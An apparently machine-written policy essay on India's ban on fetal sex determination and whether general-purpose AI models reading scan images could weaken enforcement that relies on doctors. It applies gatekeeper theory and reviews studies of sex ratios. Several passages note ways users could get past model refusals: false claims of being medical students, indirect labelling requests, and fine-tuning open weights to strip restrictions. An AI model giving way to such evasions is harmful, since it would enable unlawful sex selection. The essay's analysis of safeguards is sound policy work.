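# When general AI models can do what the law controlled through licensed professionals: lessons from the ban on fetal sex determination

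## How India bans fetal sex determination by regulating doctors, clinics and scanners

India forbids anyone to test for the sex of a fetus without a medical reason, or to tell the parents its sex. The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act of 1994 (PCPNDT Act) enforces this ban mainly by regulating the people who can carry out the tests. Doctors must hold set qualifications and keep records, clinics must register, and suppliers may sell scanners only to registered buyers. India launched the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). In them, a committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology recommended a review of the PCPNDT Act because people could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images to determine the sex of a fetus, and go on to unlawful sex selection. Sex selection means choosing the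 sex of a child, either before conception or by acting on what a test shows during pregnancy.

The recommendation is one sentence long, and the committee offered it as an example of the gaps that a wider review of Indian law might find. In general, the committee thought that existing statutes could deal with many of the risks of AI and that India needed no separate AI law for now. For instance, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover impersonation by deepfake, because a ban on impersonation applies to anyone who impersonates, whatever tool they use. The PCPNDT Act also has some prohibitions that apply to anyone, but in practice it depends on licensed people, and a family that could learn the sex of a fetus from software would not need them.

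### Why India has the law

Many Indian families have long preferred sons. In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a handbook for doctors from about 2007, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare attributed this to dowry, which a bride's family pays, and to the expectation that a son will earn, support his parents and carry on the family name. In another handbook, the ministry also cited the pressure to have small families, which leaves parents fewer chances of having a boy.

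Prenatal testing gave these families a way to act before birth. The All-India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi introduced amniocentesis in 1975 to look for congenital defects. A doctor draws about 15 cc of fluid from around the fetus through a long needle, and a laboratory examines the fetal cells in it. Their chromosomes reveal sex as well as disease. By the mid-1980s, according to the first handbook, doctors in Maharashtra, Punjab and Haryana were using the test largely to identify girls for abortion. Some clinics advertised, "Spend only Rs. 500 now, save Rs. 500,000 (on dowry) later." Ultrasound then made it possible to determine sex without a needle or a laboratory. From about the end of the fourth month, if the fetus lies the right way, the operator can see on the screen whether it has male genitals.

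Census figures show that India's child sex ratio, the number of girls per 1,000 boys aged 0 to 6, fell from 945 in 1991 to 927 in 2001 and 919 in 2011. The Supreme Court reviewed these figures in *Dr. Ramesh v State of Maharashtra*, a June 2026 judgment reproduced in the Supreme Court Observer's *Deficiencies under PCPNDT Act, 1994* (2026). The ratio fell much faster in some states. *Special programme to check the declining sex ratio*, the record of a December 2007 debate in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, shows that between 1991 and 2001 it fell from 875 to 798 in Punjab, from 879 to 819 in Haryana and from 928 to 883 in Gujarat, while in Kerala it rose from 958 to 960. In the same decade, the number of females per 1,000 males in India's whole population rose from 927 to 933, so the decline was confined to the young.

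The child sex ratio is an imperfect measure of sex selection before birth because it also reflects deaths after birth. In 2007 the health minister, Anbumani Ramadoss, listed neglect and infanticide alongside abortion among the causes of the imbalance. Sex ratios by birth order are more direct evidence of selection. Without selection, about 950 girls are born per 1,000 boys. A 1998 survey of 1.1 million households, cited in the ministry's handbook, found a ratio of 871 among first children, 759 among second children with an older sister, and 718 among third children with two older sisters. Chance alone would not make the ratio drop with each daughter a family already has. The National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 put the national sex ratio at birth at 929, and how much of any recovery is due to the law is disputed.

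Maharashtra passed the first state ban in 1988. Parliament enacted the national law on 20 September 1994, and it came into force on 1 January 1996, according to *The Pre-conception and Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition of Sex Selection) Act, 1994* (1994) in India Code, the government's register of statutes. Four years later, two campaigning organisations and the researcher Sabu George petitioned the Supreme Court about the Act, and the Court told the central government to put it fully into effect. In December 2001 the Court ordered nine companies to say which clinics had bought their ultrasound machines in the previous five years, and their responses produced a database of about 11,200 machines. In January 2002 the Court ordered officials to seal and seize any scanner in use without registration.

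Parliament then widened and renamed the Act, with effect from 14 February 2003. The amendments extended it to sex selection before conception, for example by sorting sperm. The earlier wording, in a copy kept by the Punjab and Haryana High Court, already counted ultrasonography as a prenatal diagnostic test, but the amendments added rules on who may own or sell ultrasound machines and what operators must record. By March 2006, 28,422 facilities offering ultrasound had registered.

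### What the Act forbids and requires

The *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994*, as amended, contains three central prohibitions. Section 6 bars anyone from conducting a prenatal diagnostic technique, including ultrasound, "for the purpose of determining the sex of a foetus". Section 3A bars anyone, including fertility specialists, from carrying out sex selection. Section 5 bars anyone from communicating the sex of the fetus to the woman, her relatives or anybody else "by words, signs or in any other manner".

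To enforce those rules directly, an official would have to know what a doctor intended and what the doctor said in private. Most of the Act therefore regulates things that an inspector can check.

Any clinic, laboratory or counselling centre that has an ultrasound machine, or "any other technology capable of undertaking determination of sex of foetus", must register before it opens. A vehicle with a portable scanner counts as a clinic. Registered premises may employ only people with prescribed qualifications, and even a qualified doctor may not perform the tests anywhere else. Section 3B forbids the sale of ultrasound machines, or any other equipment capable of detecting fetal sex, to unregistered buyers. Manufacturers must also tell the authorities which clinics and practitioners have bought their machines.

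For every scan of a pregnant woman, the clinic fills in Form F, which the Supreme Court reproduced in full in its June 2026 judgment. The clinic records the number and ages of the woman's living sons and daughters, who referred her, how far the pregnancy has gone, the reason for the scan, the result and who received it. Doctors may refer patients to themselves, but a warning on the form excludes clients who walk in and request the test. The woman signs a statement that she does not want to know the sex of the fetus, and the doctor signs another that he or she has "neither detected nor disclosed" it. Clinics keep these papers for at least two years. According to Radiopaedia's *The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition Of Sex Selection) Act*, a summary for radiologists, they also send the local authority a report of each month's tests by the fifth day of the next month.

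Under section 4, any gap or error in the scan record counts as a breach of the ban on determining or disclosing sex unless the person who did the scan proves otherwise. The Supreme Court upheld this reversal of the burden of proof in 2019, reasoning that the records are often the only way to check that a clinic is not determining sex. In the 2026 case, a doctor argued that the blanks in his forms were technical slips, but the Court disagreed and let the prosecution continue. The rule allows prosecution when a doctor may have told a patient the sex without leaving evidence, but it also exposes a doctor who was merely careless with the forms to the same charge as one who deliberately broke the ban.

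The Act allows doctors to use prenatal diagnostic techniques to look for chromosomal abnormalities, genetic metabolic diseases, inherited blood disorders, congenital anomalies and sex-linked diseases. They must record a ground for the test, such as a mother over 35, two or more miscarriages, exposure to harmful drugs or radiation, or a family history of genetic disease. Form F makes an exception to the ban on sex determination for diagnosing sex-linked diseases such as haemophilia and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although Radiopaedia describes the ban as absolute. These diseases mainly affect boys, so the sex of the fetus is part of the diagnosis. A technical block on the same knowledge would need the same exception, or these families would lose that part of the diagnosis.

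Section 22 bans advertising for sex determination or sex selection in any form, the internet included, on pain of up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees. The other main penalties fall on two groups:

| Who | First offence | Later offences |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, clinic owners and clinic staff who break the Act or its rules | Up to 3 years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees | Up to 5 years and up to 50,000 rupees |
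| People who seek out a clinic, doctor or other person for sex selection or an unlawful test | Up to 3 years and up to 50,000 rupees | Up to 5 years and up to 100,000 rupees |

The fines are small for a working doctor, and the threat to the licence is probably a stronger deterrent. Once a court frames charges, the state medical council can suspend the doctor's registration. The council removes the doctor's name from the register for five years after a first conviction and permanently after a second. A woman who was compelled to have the test commits no offence, and a court must presume that her husband or another relative compelled her unless someone proves otherwise.

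Enforcement belongs to officials called Appropriate Authorities, who are mostly from the health service and so largely medical, like the people they supervise. They grant and cancel registrations, search premises and seize machines. A court can take up a case only on a complaint from such an authority, or from a person or organisation that has given the authority at least fifteen days' notice. In August 2026 the Supreme Court held that the police may play only a supplementary role, because the subject is technical and may call for medical knowledge (Business Standard, *Police can't probe PCPNDT Act offences, designated authorities must*, 2026). In November 2026 the Court closed a petition on the Act's implementation that the Voluntary Health Association of Punjab had filed in 2006. According to *Supreme Court Disposes Of 2006 Plea Seeking Better Implementation Of PC&PNDT Act* (Anjum, 2026),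 Parliament and the government had since amended the rules so much that the case no longer needed to continue.

### A legal scan and a silent doctor

Women can still have ultrasound scans under this scheme. Form F lists 23 acceptable reasons for a scan, at least one of which could apply to almost any pregnancy. They include confirming and dating the pregnancy, counting the fetuses, checking growth, locating the placenta and looking for structural defects. When a member of parliament asked in 2007 about a ban on sex determination tests, Ramadoss replied that India had nearly 32,000 ultrasound machines and could not prohibit them, because ultrasound was "more life-saver than a life-taker".

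Doctors therefore come across the forbidden information during lawful work. A doctor who checks a fetus for defects in the fifth month may well see its genitals, despite the declaration on the form about not detecting them. The Act can ensure that the person who sees them is trained, registered, on record and afraid of losing a career, and so keeps quiet. Lawyers and economists call such a person a gatekeeper, meaning a third party who can prevent a wrong by withholding a service and whom the law makes liable for providing it. The ministry's handbook tells doctors bluntly, "Sex selection is possible only because you say YES." It explains that the law targets them because only medical professionals can use prenatal diagnostic techniques.

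That was true in 2007, but AI may make it partly untrue. Someone still has to hold the probe and produce the image, but reading the image is a separate step. If the family can get a picture or video of the scan, software could read it later and elsewhere, after a doctor has complied with every rule.

It is arguable whether the present Act covers the use of an AI model to determine fetal sex from an existing scan. The duty not to disclose the sex applies to a "person", which a model is not, though the company that runs it might be. The definition of a prenatal diagnostic test mentions ultrasonography and the analysis of blood, tissue and fluids, but not the later analysis of an image that a doctor took for a lawful reason. A court could stretch "any other technology capable of undertaking determination of sex of foetus" to include a computer program. But then every laptop and phone able to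 run or access the program would count as equipment that only registered clinics may buy, and no health department could administer such a rule.

### General-purpose models and four proposed substitutes

Like a scanner, a program built to analyse fetal scans has a maker and a known purpose, and the state can license it. A general-purpose AI model is harder to fit into this system. It is trained on broad data, such as text and images from the internet, and does many tasks that nobody specifically built it to do. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT are of this type, and many accept a picture together with a question about it. Testing is needed to establish whether they can read a fetal scan well enough to matter for the ban.

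A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in questions. Others publish them, and anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can improve a skill, so someone with a collection of labelled scans might use it to teach a model to read them better. It can also change how willing a model is to answer.

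Four methods are candidates for the doctor's place:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests although it could answer them. It comes closest to the doctor's duty of silence, and developers often add an output filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks the forbidden ones.
- Data filtering leaves material out of the training data, here perhaps labelled fetal scans and texts on how to interpret them, in the hope that the model never acquires the skill.
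- Unlearning alters a model after training so that it loses specific knowledge. Like data filtering, it is a form of capability suppression, which aims to leave a model unable, and not merely unwilling, to do a task. The PCPNDT Act has no counterpart to this, since it never required doctors to be ignorant of what male genitals look like on a screen.
- Deployment restrictions limit who may use a model, where, or for what, and someone outside the model enforces them. A rule that only registered clinics may submit fetal scans to an AI service would be one, and it would carry the Act's system of registration over from scanners to software.

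## Theory: when controlling an intermediary can enforce a ban

The standard account of enforcement through third parties is the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman asked when the law should punish people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of a wrong but could have prevented it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud or employers who hire illegal immigrants. The article deals with one group of them, gatekeepers.

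Suppose a couple with two daughters is expecting a third child and would end the pregnancy if they knew it was a girl. At present, they cannot find out without a doctor, who has a reason to refuse because telling them could lead to prison and the loss of a career.

States use gatekeepers largely to save money. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation on law and economics, explains that authorities with limited budgets cannot make up for catching few offenders by raising penalties. Some offenders cannot pay a large fine, for instance, and prison is expensive. A gatekeeper who already deals with the offender can often detect wrongdoing earlier than the state can, and at lower cost.

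### Kraakman's four conditions

Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quoted Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability and applied them to the internet. There are four:

1. The wrong is serious, and no penalty that the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have no private incentive to prevent it, or too weak a one.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
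4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

The first two conditions concern whether the state needs gatekeepers. If the threat of prison deterred the couple, or if every doctor refused them out of conscience, the state would not need to make doctors enforce the ban. The other two concern whether the strategy will work. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, because a gatekeeper's new duties can strain its relations with everyone else it serves.

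Huang nearly reverses the second condition, saying that a suitable gatekeeper already has some reason to prevent the wrong, so the state spends less on disciplining it. Kraakman's version is probably about when the state has to step in, and Huang's about whom it can recruit most cheaply.

Kraakman also distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper might do. Bouncers turn people away using a simple criterion. Chaperones monitor their clients over a long relationship. Whistleblowers report suspected wrongs to the authorities. Doctors under the PCPNDT Act are partly bouncers, since they must refuse anyone who asks for the sex of a fetus, and partly chaperones, since they must judge whether a patient has a medical reason for a test.

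### Four steps from the scan to the decision

In the fifth month of pregnancy, the woman has a routine scan for defects. Four things have to happen for the couple to act on the sex of the fetus.

| Step | Who does it today | Could a model take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining an image | A trained operator with a scanner in a registered clinic | No. Software might guide an untrained hand, but someone still needs a scanner |
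| Reading the image | The same operator, usually during the scan | Yes, if the model is accurate enough and the image shows the right part of the body |
| Telling the couple | The operator, whom the law orders to keep silent | Yes. The couple receive the answer directly |
| Acting on the answer | The couple, who normally need a doctor for an abortion at this stage | No |

Because the doctor often sees the sex of the fetus during the scan anyway, the Act in practice controls whether the doctor discloses it, not whether the doctor sees it. If a model reads a photograph or recording of the scan for the couple, it can identify the sex and tell them in one step, so the doctor's silence no longer works as one of the Act's controls.

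The control points on either side remain. Clinics still decide which images to release, and a couple who receive only images of the head and spine have nothing a model could use to determine sex. The ban on communicating sex "in any other manner" might already cover a doctor who deliberately hands over a revealing image. Barring clinics from releasing any images would make the ban harder to evade, but it would also hurt women who want a second opinion on a suspected fetal heart defect.

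After the couple learn the sex of the fetus, they still need someone to perform the abortion, which gives the law a last control point. According to Nyaaya's *What is sex selection?*, a public guide to Indian law, an abortion that results from sex determination is a crime. India's abortion law also relies on registered doctors, and the sex of the fetus is not a lawful ground. But this control is weaker than it looks, because the couple can give another reason and the doctor may never learn that they know the sex.

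The work is divided differently for a cell-free DNA test, which analyzes fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood and can show sex from about the tenth week. A laboratory both runs the test and interprets the result, so a model that interprets pictures doesn't help the couple unless the laboratory gives them raw data.

A couple who want to learn the sex of a fetus need at least one gatekeeper to agree at every step. Each additional step that needs a gatekeeper's agreement therefore strengthens the ban, but additional gatekeepers at the same step weaken it because the couple can try another if one refuses. A model that reads scans weakens the ban in this way, since the couple can use it when the doctor won't tell them the sex.

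### Tens of thousands of clinics

Clinics meet Kraakman's first two conditions fairly easily. The couple is hard to deter directly, because both they and the doctor want secrecy and are unlikely to complain to the authorities, and a few words in a consulting room leave no evidence. Private incentives mostly favour disclosing the sex, since a doctor who tells the couple earns a fee and one who refuses may lose a patient. Many doctors presumably refuse on principle, but clinics still advertised sex tests in the 1980s, so principle alone did not prevent the practice.

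The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the couple need only one doctor among all of India's registered clinics who will tell them the sex. Suppose that a share *p* of clinics obey the law and that the couple ask *n* of them at random. The chance that at least one tells them is 1 − *p*ⁿ. If 95% of clinics obey, a couple have about a 40% chance of an answer after trying ten clinics and about a 64% chance after twenty. Even if 99% obey, trying twenty gives them about an 18% chance. These figures are only an illustration, and real couples do not search at random. A relative or local agent who knows a willing doctor can take them straight there, while a couple who fear exposure may give up after one refusal.

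Huang describes the same problem among banks that must screen customers for money laundering. Offenders shop around, so each bank has a reason to be visibly stricter than its rivals to drive offenders elsewhere. Banks may spend more on checks than the checks are worth to society, or drop risky customers, as some did by leaving Caribbean countries. Honest people with unusual circumstances then lose their accounts. The equivalent in India would be a doctor who stops scanning pregnant women because a paperwork error could lead to prosecution.

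When gatekeepers compete, Huang suggests holding them liable for negligence or for failing to carry out specified acts, because either rule can limit how much harm shifts from one gatekeeper to another. India's Form F works somewhat like this, since doctors are liable for gaps in the paperwork.

Clinics meet the fourth condition rather well, because the couple have to tell the doctor what they want, whereas Kraakman's accountants have to discover what their clients are hiding. The doctor can comply by not revealing the sex of the fetus, whatever the couple's motives. The state has the larger burden of supervising all those clinics. Supervision has also been difficult with American employers, whom the law expects to check that their workers may lawfully work. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a 2006 law review article, calls the effort to enlist these employers a "chronic failure" and proposes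 incentives for informants, victims and even the targeted wrongdoers to monitor them. The PCPNDT Act allows some private monitoring, since an outside organisation can bring a complaint after giving notice. But the organisation would have to learn what the doctor told the couple, and everyone in the room may want to keep that secret.

Huang also finds that catching more wrongdoers may do more to keep gatekeepers careful than punishing a few severely. When the authorities catch few offenders, they also catch few of the gatekeepers who failed to stop them. Rare prosecutions of families would therefore give doctors little reason to refuse a couple's request, even if the sentences were long.

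### When software removes the intermediary

Zittrain's history is about copyright and defamation, but it describes a change much like the shift from clinics to models. Before computer networks, anyone who wanted to copy films or music on a large scale had to invest in equipment and distribution. That usually meant running a business, which the authorities could find. The internet allowed the same amount of copying through small favours among friends and strangers. The US Congress responded in 1997 by making it a crime to share copyrighted works even without seeking a profit, but it did not increase enforcement funding to match, and the law did not bring copying back down to its earlier level.

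Lawmakers had more success with intermediaries. Under a 1998 statute, companies that host other people's files are safe from copyright claims if they promptly remove a file when the copyright owner complains. Hosts therefore act on the complainant's word, which harms some innocent users. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, used such complaints to get leaked emails about its machines' weaknesses removed from a website that students ran at Swarthmore College. The students sued, and Diebold paid $125,000 for knowingly misrepresenting its rights.

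Peer-to-peer software then let users' computers exchange files directly, often without any central service that a court could shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed such software. Zittrain observed that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of these programs.

Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software developers. Regulators might require developers to keep the power to recall or change installed programs, or even to write programs that disabled other people's software. This idea rests on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that no technology is inherently unregulable, since people built it and can build it differently. Lessig and Zittrain both worried about where this could lead, because a computer that lets a government remove one forbidden program gives its owner less control.

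Models now come in both forms that Zittrain contrasted. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can change it at any time for everyone who uses it afterwards. An open-weight model is more like peer-to-peer software, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. If the couple's cousin has a copy on a laptop, the cousin can use it to read the scan as a favour, so the couple does not need to buy that service from a clinic.

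### A handful of developers

Kraakman's first condition still applies, perhaps more strongly. The couple have the same motives, and the authorities are even less likely to catch them if they consult a model at home. Developers' private incentives differ from doctors'. A developer earns almost nothing from interpreting a single scan and might fear a scandal in India. But parents in many countries can legally learn the sex of a fetus, so a developer with customers around the world has little commercial reason to withhold it from all of them.

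The case for using developers as gatekeepers rests mainly on how few of them there are. In the foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, S. Krishnan, the senior official at the ministry responsible, complained that "a few global players" held most of the computing power, data and models. This concentration is bad for Indian industry but makes enforcement easier, because a regulator could deal with a few well-known companies instead of inspecting tens of thousands of clinics. A single change by a developer would reach every user of its hosted model at once. If the change worked, a couple would gain nothing by asking the same model from another town, and there would be no doctor involved whom they could bribe. The company could also keep a record of requests, although storing pregnant women's scans would be a serious privacy risk.

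American regulators have already given some of the largest firms this kind of duty by making them police other businesses (Van Loo, 2020, *Virginia Law Review*).

Developers may also find it hard to present themselves as mere carriers of information. In two American defamation cases from the 1990s, one court treated an online service that screened its users' messages as a publisher, while another treated a service that it believed did not screen them as a distributor, with less responsibility. India's Information Technology Act similarly protects intermediaries that do not initiate a transmission, choose its recipient or modify its contents. According to the *Guidelines*, this immunity would not cover many AI systems, because they generate or modify content. A model that tells the couple "it's a girl" generates those words itself instead of passing on another user's message.

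Yet the same committee wanted the law to be clearer about who is responsible, and a February 2026 government summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* still found "insufficient clarity" about how to divide liability among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. Parliament could settle that by amending the law, but four other problems are harder to solve.

Open-weight models pose the most serious problem. Kraakman's third condition requires gatekeepers to stop the wrong whatever alternatives exist, so enforcement depends on the most permissive model that the couple can reach and that reads scans well enough. If five companies always block the request but a sixth has released a capable model for anyone to download, the couple can use the sixth. Anyone who has the weights can also alter them, which may remove restrictions that the developer built in.

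Many suppliers are also outside India. The state can seize a scanner in Punjab, but it has much less power over a foreign company with no office or staff in the country. The state could order internet providers to block that company's service, but this would not remove copies of a model already on people's laptops.

A model also has less evidence of the user's purpose than a doctor does. The doctor meets the woman, takes her history and records how many sons and daughters she has, while the model receives only an image and a sentence that may be false. The couple could say that they live in Spain, that they are medical students, or that haemophilia runs in the family. They could also avoid mentioning sex and ask the model to label every structure in the picture. The developer could block all such questions about fetal scans, as a bouncer would, but that would also stop a radiologist who was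 diagnosing a sex-linked disease. To act as a chaperone instead, the developer would need reliable information about who was asking and why. Programmes that give vetted professionals wider access are an attempt to supply that information from outside the model.

Finally, a developer has no professional licence that a regulator can revoke. The medical council can end a doctor's career with little harm to patients, who can go to another doctor. If the government barred a general-purpose model because it had told some couples the sex of a fetus, programmers, students and businesses who use it for other things would lose it too. Companies know this, so the threat is less believable. Fines are easier to impose, but they would have to be far larger than the PCPNDT Act's 10,000 rupees to matter to a company.

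India's industrial policy may make developers less suitable as gatekeepers over time. The government is helping four start-ups to build Indian models, and the February 2026 summary says that AI should not be "concentrated in a handful of firms or geographies". The *Guidelines* also encourage small, efficient models, which are generally the easiest to run on a private computer. These policies have good economic reasons behind them, but each additional capable developer is another that the health authorities would have to supervise. The committee also generally prefers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, which is hard to reconcile with any order to remove a skill from a model.

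Developers are therefore better gatekeepers than clinics for the models they host, but they can do very little about the copies they have given away. Controlling the hosted models could still help, because most couples do not know how to run a model themselves. If they pay someone else to do it, that person becomes a new intermediary, and the Act's ban on advertising already applies if that person advertises. The police and health authorities would again have to find many small providers, but without a register of who owns the equipment.

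### How many couples would switch

Kraakman's conditions help compare gatekeepers, but they do not show how many couples would use a model if they could. Suppose that *N* couples a year want to know the sex of a fetus and that the present law stops a share *b* of them. Of the couples it stops, a share *s* would try a model, and a share *r* of those who tried would get an answer they were willing to act on. The number of additional sex determinations each year is then *N* × *b* × *s* × *r*.

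In an invented example with 100,000 couples, and *s* and *r* both at one half, a law that now stops 10% of the couples would let through 2,500 more, while one that now stops 60% would let through 15,000 more. Models do the most damage where the existing ban works best, because a new route changes little if most couples can already find a willing doctor.

The share of couples who would switch to a model is especially hard to guess. A model might be cheaper than an illegal scan, and a couple could use it without trusting a stranger to keep their secret. But a wrong answer could lead them to abort the son they wanted. Some would want a doctor to confirm the answer, so they would still need a professional whom the law already controls.

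Couples who already pay a doctor to break the law might switch too. That would take business away from the clinics that inspectors know how to investigate, without necessarily changing how many girls are born. A fall in convictions of doctors could then mean that fewer couples were learning the sex of the fetus, or only that fewer were learning it from doctors.

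## Natural experiments: did the bans change who was born?

A model that reads scans can undo only the effect the ban now has, so it matters how many couples the ban stops from learning the sex of the fetus. Nobody can count the couples who wanted an illegal test and failed to get one, so researchers have studied whether the share of girls among births rose after the bans took effect.

If one state adopts a ban years before the others, it can serve as a comparison when the others come under a ban. The change in its sex ratio over that later period shows roughly how the other states' ratios would have moved with no new law. Subtracting that change from the change in the other states gives the effect of the law, provided that the ratios would otherwise have moved in parallel.

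### Maharashtra as the yardstick

Maharashtra had its own ban from 1988, so the national law of 1996 changed little there. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, used the state as their comparison. They matched the 1991 and 2001 censuses for more than half a million villages and about 1,450 towns and studied the change in each place's child sex ratio. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between places, such as language. They also adjusted for factors that changed over time, including literacy, caste composition and, in villages, irrigation, schools and clinics.

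Girls became scarcer almost everywhere, but Maharashtra had a larger fall than the average of the other states. In its villages, the average child sex ratio fell by 28.4 points, from 966.7 to 938.3, while in the villages of 18 other large states it fell by 8.8. The difference, about 20 points, is the crude estimate of what the national law did. Adjusted estimates depend on which places are compared:

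| Places compared | Change in Maharashtra | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect of the law (girls per 1,000 boys) | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages in sub-districts on the state border | −20.3 | −13.5 | +13.1 | None |
| Other villages in the border districts | −26.6 | −6.8 | +19.9 | 10% level |
| Villages in Maharashtra and neighbouring states, outside the border districts | −34.3 | −7.2 | +26.4 | 5% level |
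| All villages in 19 large states | −28.4 | −8.8 | +13.7 or +23.3, depending on the model | 5% level |
| All towns in 19 large states | −40.9 | −28.7 | +13.9 | 5% level |

(An effect is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.) Three smaller samples of towns showed no significant effect. Nandi and Deolalikar used the lower of their two estimates for all villages, 13.7, to calculate that the law had saved at least 106,000 girls: about 81,500 in villages and, by extrapolation, 24,500 in towns.

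They expected a weak result along the border. Before 1996, a couple in Maharashtra could cross into a state with no ban and have the test there. If most couples crossed, the state's own law achieved little in those villages, and the national law would have helped both sides equally. That would fail Kraakman's third condition, that gatekeepers prevent the wrong whatever alternatives the market offers. But the border estimate is almost as large as the lowest national estimate and differs mainly in being less precise, so it is weak evidence that couples crossed the border.

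The estimate depends on Maharashtra being a good comparison for the other states, and Nandi and Deolalikar concede that the evidence for parallel trends is "not fully conclusive". Maharashtra is one of India's richer states. If private scanning clinics multiplied faster there than elsewhere in the 1990s, its ratio of girls to boys would have fallen more for that reason, and the estimate would wrongly include the difference as an effect of the national law. The same would happen if Maharashtra's ban had worked at first and then weakened as doctors learned how to evade it. Another bias makes the estimate too low, because the oldest children in the 1991 census were born before Maharashtra's ban, so the share of the state's children born under a ban also rose during the decade.

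Studies using other data have had mixed results. *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination?* (Dasgupta and Sharma, 2021) summarises two that found an effect. Nandi, working alone with a large household survey, found that the ban raised the odds of a female birth (the number of girls divided by the number of boys) by 1%. This is about 9 more girls per 1,000 boys, less than the census estimates. Rastogi and Sharma found that the probability of a female birth rose by 2.5 percentage points, mostly among poorer rural families, who probably had fewer private clinics within reach. Subramanian and Selvaraj, whose work Nandi and Deolalikar cite, compared births before and after 1996 in five national surveys and found no significant change.

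The rural result fits the idea that a ban works best when people have few professionals to ask. In one of their models, Nandi and Deolalikar found 3 to 8 fewer girls per 1,000 boys in villages that had gained a registered private practitioner or a community health worker. They suggest that these workers made it easier to get a test or an abortion.

### How a ratio can worsen while a law works

Many critics have judged the Act by the census alone. In 2011 India's home secretary, G. K. Pillai, said that forty years of measures had not affected the child sex ratio. Tabaie (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Stopping female feticide in India* (*Journal of Global Health*) because the ratio had kept falling from one census to the next.

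A falling ratio does not show that the law had no effect, because the ratio might have fallen further without it. In villages outside Maharashtra, the average fell from 954.8 to 946.0 during the 1990s. If Nandi and Deolalikar are right, it would have fallen to between 923 and 932 without the law, so the law slowed the decline but did not stop it.

The pressure was probably growing. Ultrasound cost half as much as amniocentesis, some machines were portable, and freer imports made them much more common after 1995. Families were also shrinking, with fertility falling from 3.36 children per woman in 1990–92 to 2.84 in 1998–99 and 2.4 in 2010–12 (Jejeebhoy, Acharya and colleagues, 2015, *Addressing Gender-Biased Sex Selection in Haryana, India*). A couple who plan five children will very probably have a son by chance, but a couple who plan two have about a one in four chance of having only girls.

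Still, people could defend even a useless law by saying "it would have been worse" without it, so the claim needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Tabaie has no comparison group and so cannot rule the argument out. Nandi and Deolalikar do have one, but its history fits poorly with their conclusion, because the state that had banned the tests longest did worse in the 1990s than the others did on average.

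Ahankari, Myles and colleagues studied all births registered in Maharashtra from 1980 to 2011 in *Banning of fetal sex determination and changes in sex ratio in India* (2015). The sex ratio at birth fell from about 900 girls per 1,000 boys in 1980 to 808 in 2003, then recovered to 861 by 2011. They used joinpoint regression, which fits straight lines to a series and finds the years in which the slope changes, and estimated that the turning point came in 2004 (95% confidence interval 2002 to 2006). Parliament's amendments had taken effect in February 2003, and they thought the stronger law might explain the recovery. In a letter to the *BMJ*, *PCPNDT seems to benefit India's birth sex ratios* (2016), they argued that India should consider this possible benefit when debating whether to lift the ban.

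The timing is suggestive, but Ahankari and colleagues had no comparison state, and anything else that changed in Maharashtra around 2004 would fit equally well. The registration figures are also doubtful. A ratio of 900 in 1980, before ultrasound was widely available, suggests that families registered sons more reliably than daughters, so part of the later recovery could be better registration of girls. The census shows no recovery by 2011, when the state's child sex ratio was 894. Ten years earlier the average had been 938 in its villages and 901 in its towns. (Children counted in 2011 were born over the previous seven years, so a recent improvement would show up only partly.)

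The registration series provides less evidence that the 1988 law worked. The sex ratio worsened at a steady rate from 1980 to 2004, and that rate did not change when Maharashtra banned the tests or when the national Act came into force. But Nandi and Deolalikar found a clear break after 1988 in survey data on the state's surviving children. The two sources conflict, and neither is reliable enough to outweigh the other.

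The early ban probably saved some girls, perhaps 10 to 25 per 1,000 boys, though the evidence does not rule out an effect of zero. Even this is somewhat surprising, because the census estimates cover the years to 2001, before the Supreme Court forced officials to trace and register scanners. Tabaie makes the fair point that it is hard to tell whether a law like this has failed because controlling doctors does not work or because officials hardly tried.

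### The girls who were born, and their mothers

A ban on sex determination does not remove parents' preference for sons. Parents who would have aborted a girl may give her less food and care than a son, or keep having children until they have a boy. Dasgupta and Sharma tested for both using four rounds of the National Family Health Survey, from 1992–93 to 2015–16. They compared children born before and after the bans of 1988 in Maharashtra, 1996 in most of India and 2003 in Jammu and Kashmir. Their main analysis covered births from 1985 to 2005 and compared sisters with brothers born to the same mother, so that a family's wealth or general attitudes could not explain differences between them.

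Newborn boys are biologically more fragile than girls, and without discrimination they die more often. The bans were followed by a sharp narrowing of that difference:

| Age at death | Average deaths per 1,000 births | Girls' advantage before the ban (fewer deaths per 1,000) | Girls' advantage after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 43.7 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| Under 1 year | 62.8 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
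| Under 5 years | 72.3 | 10.0 | 2.2 |

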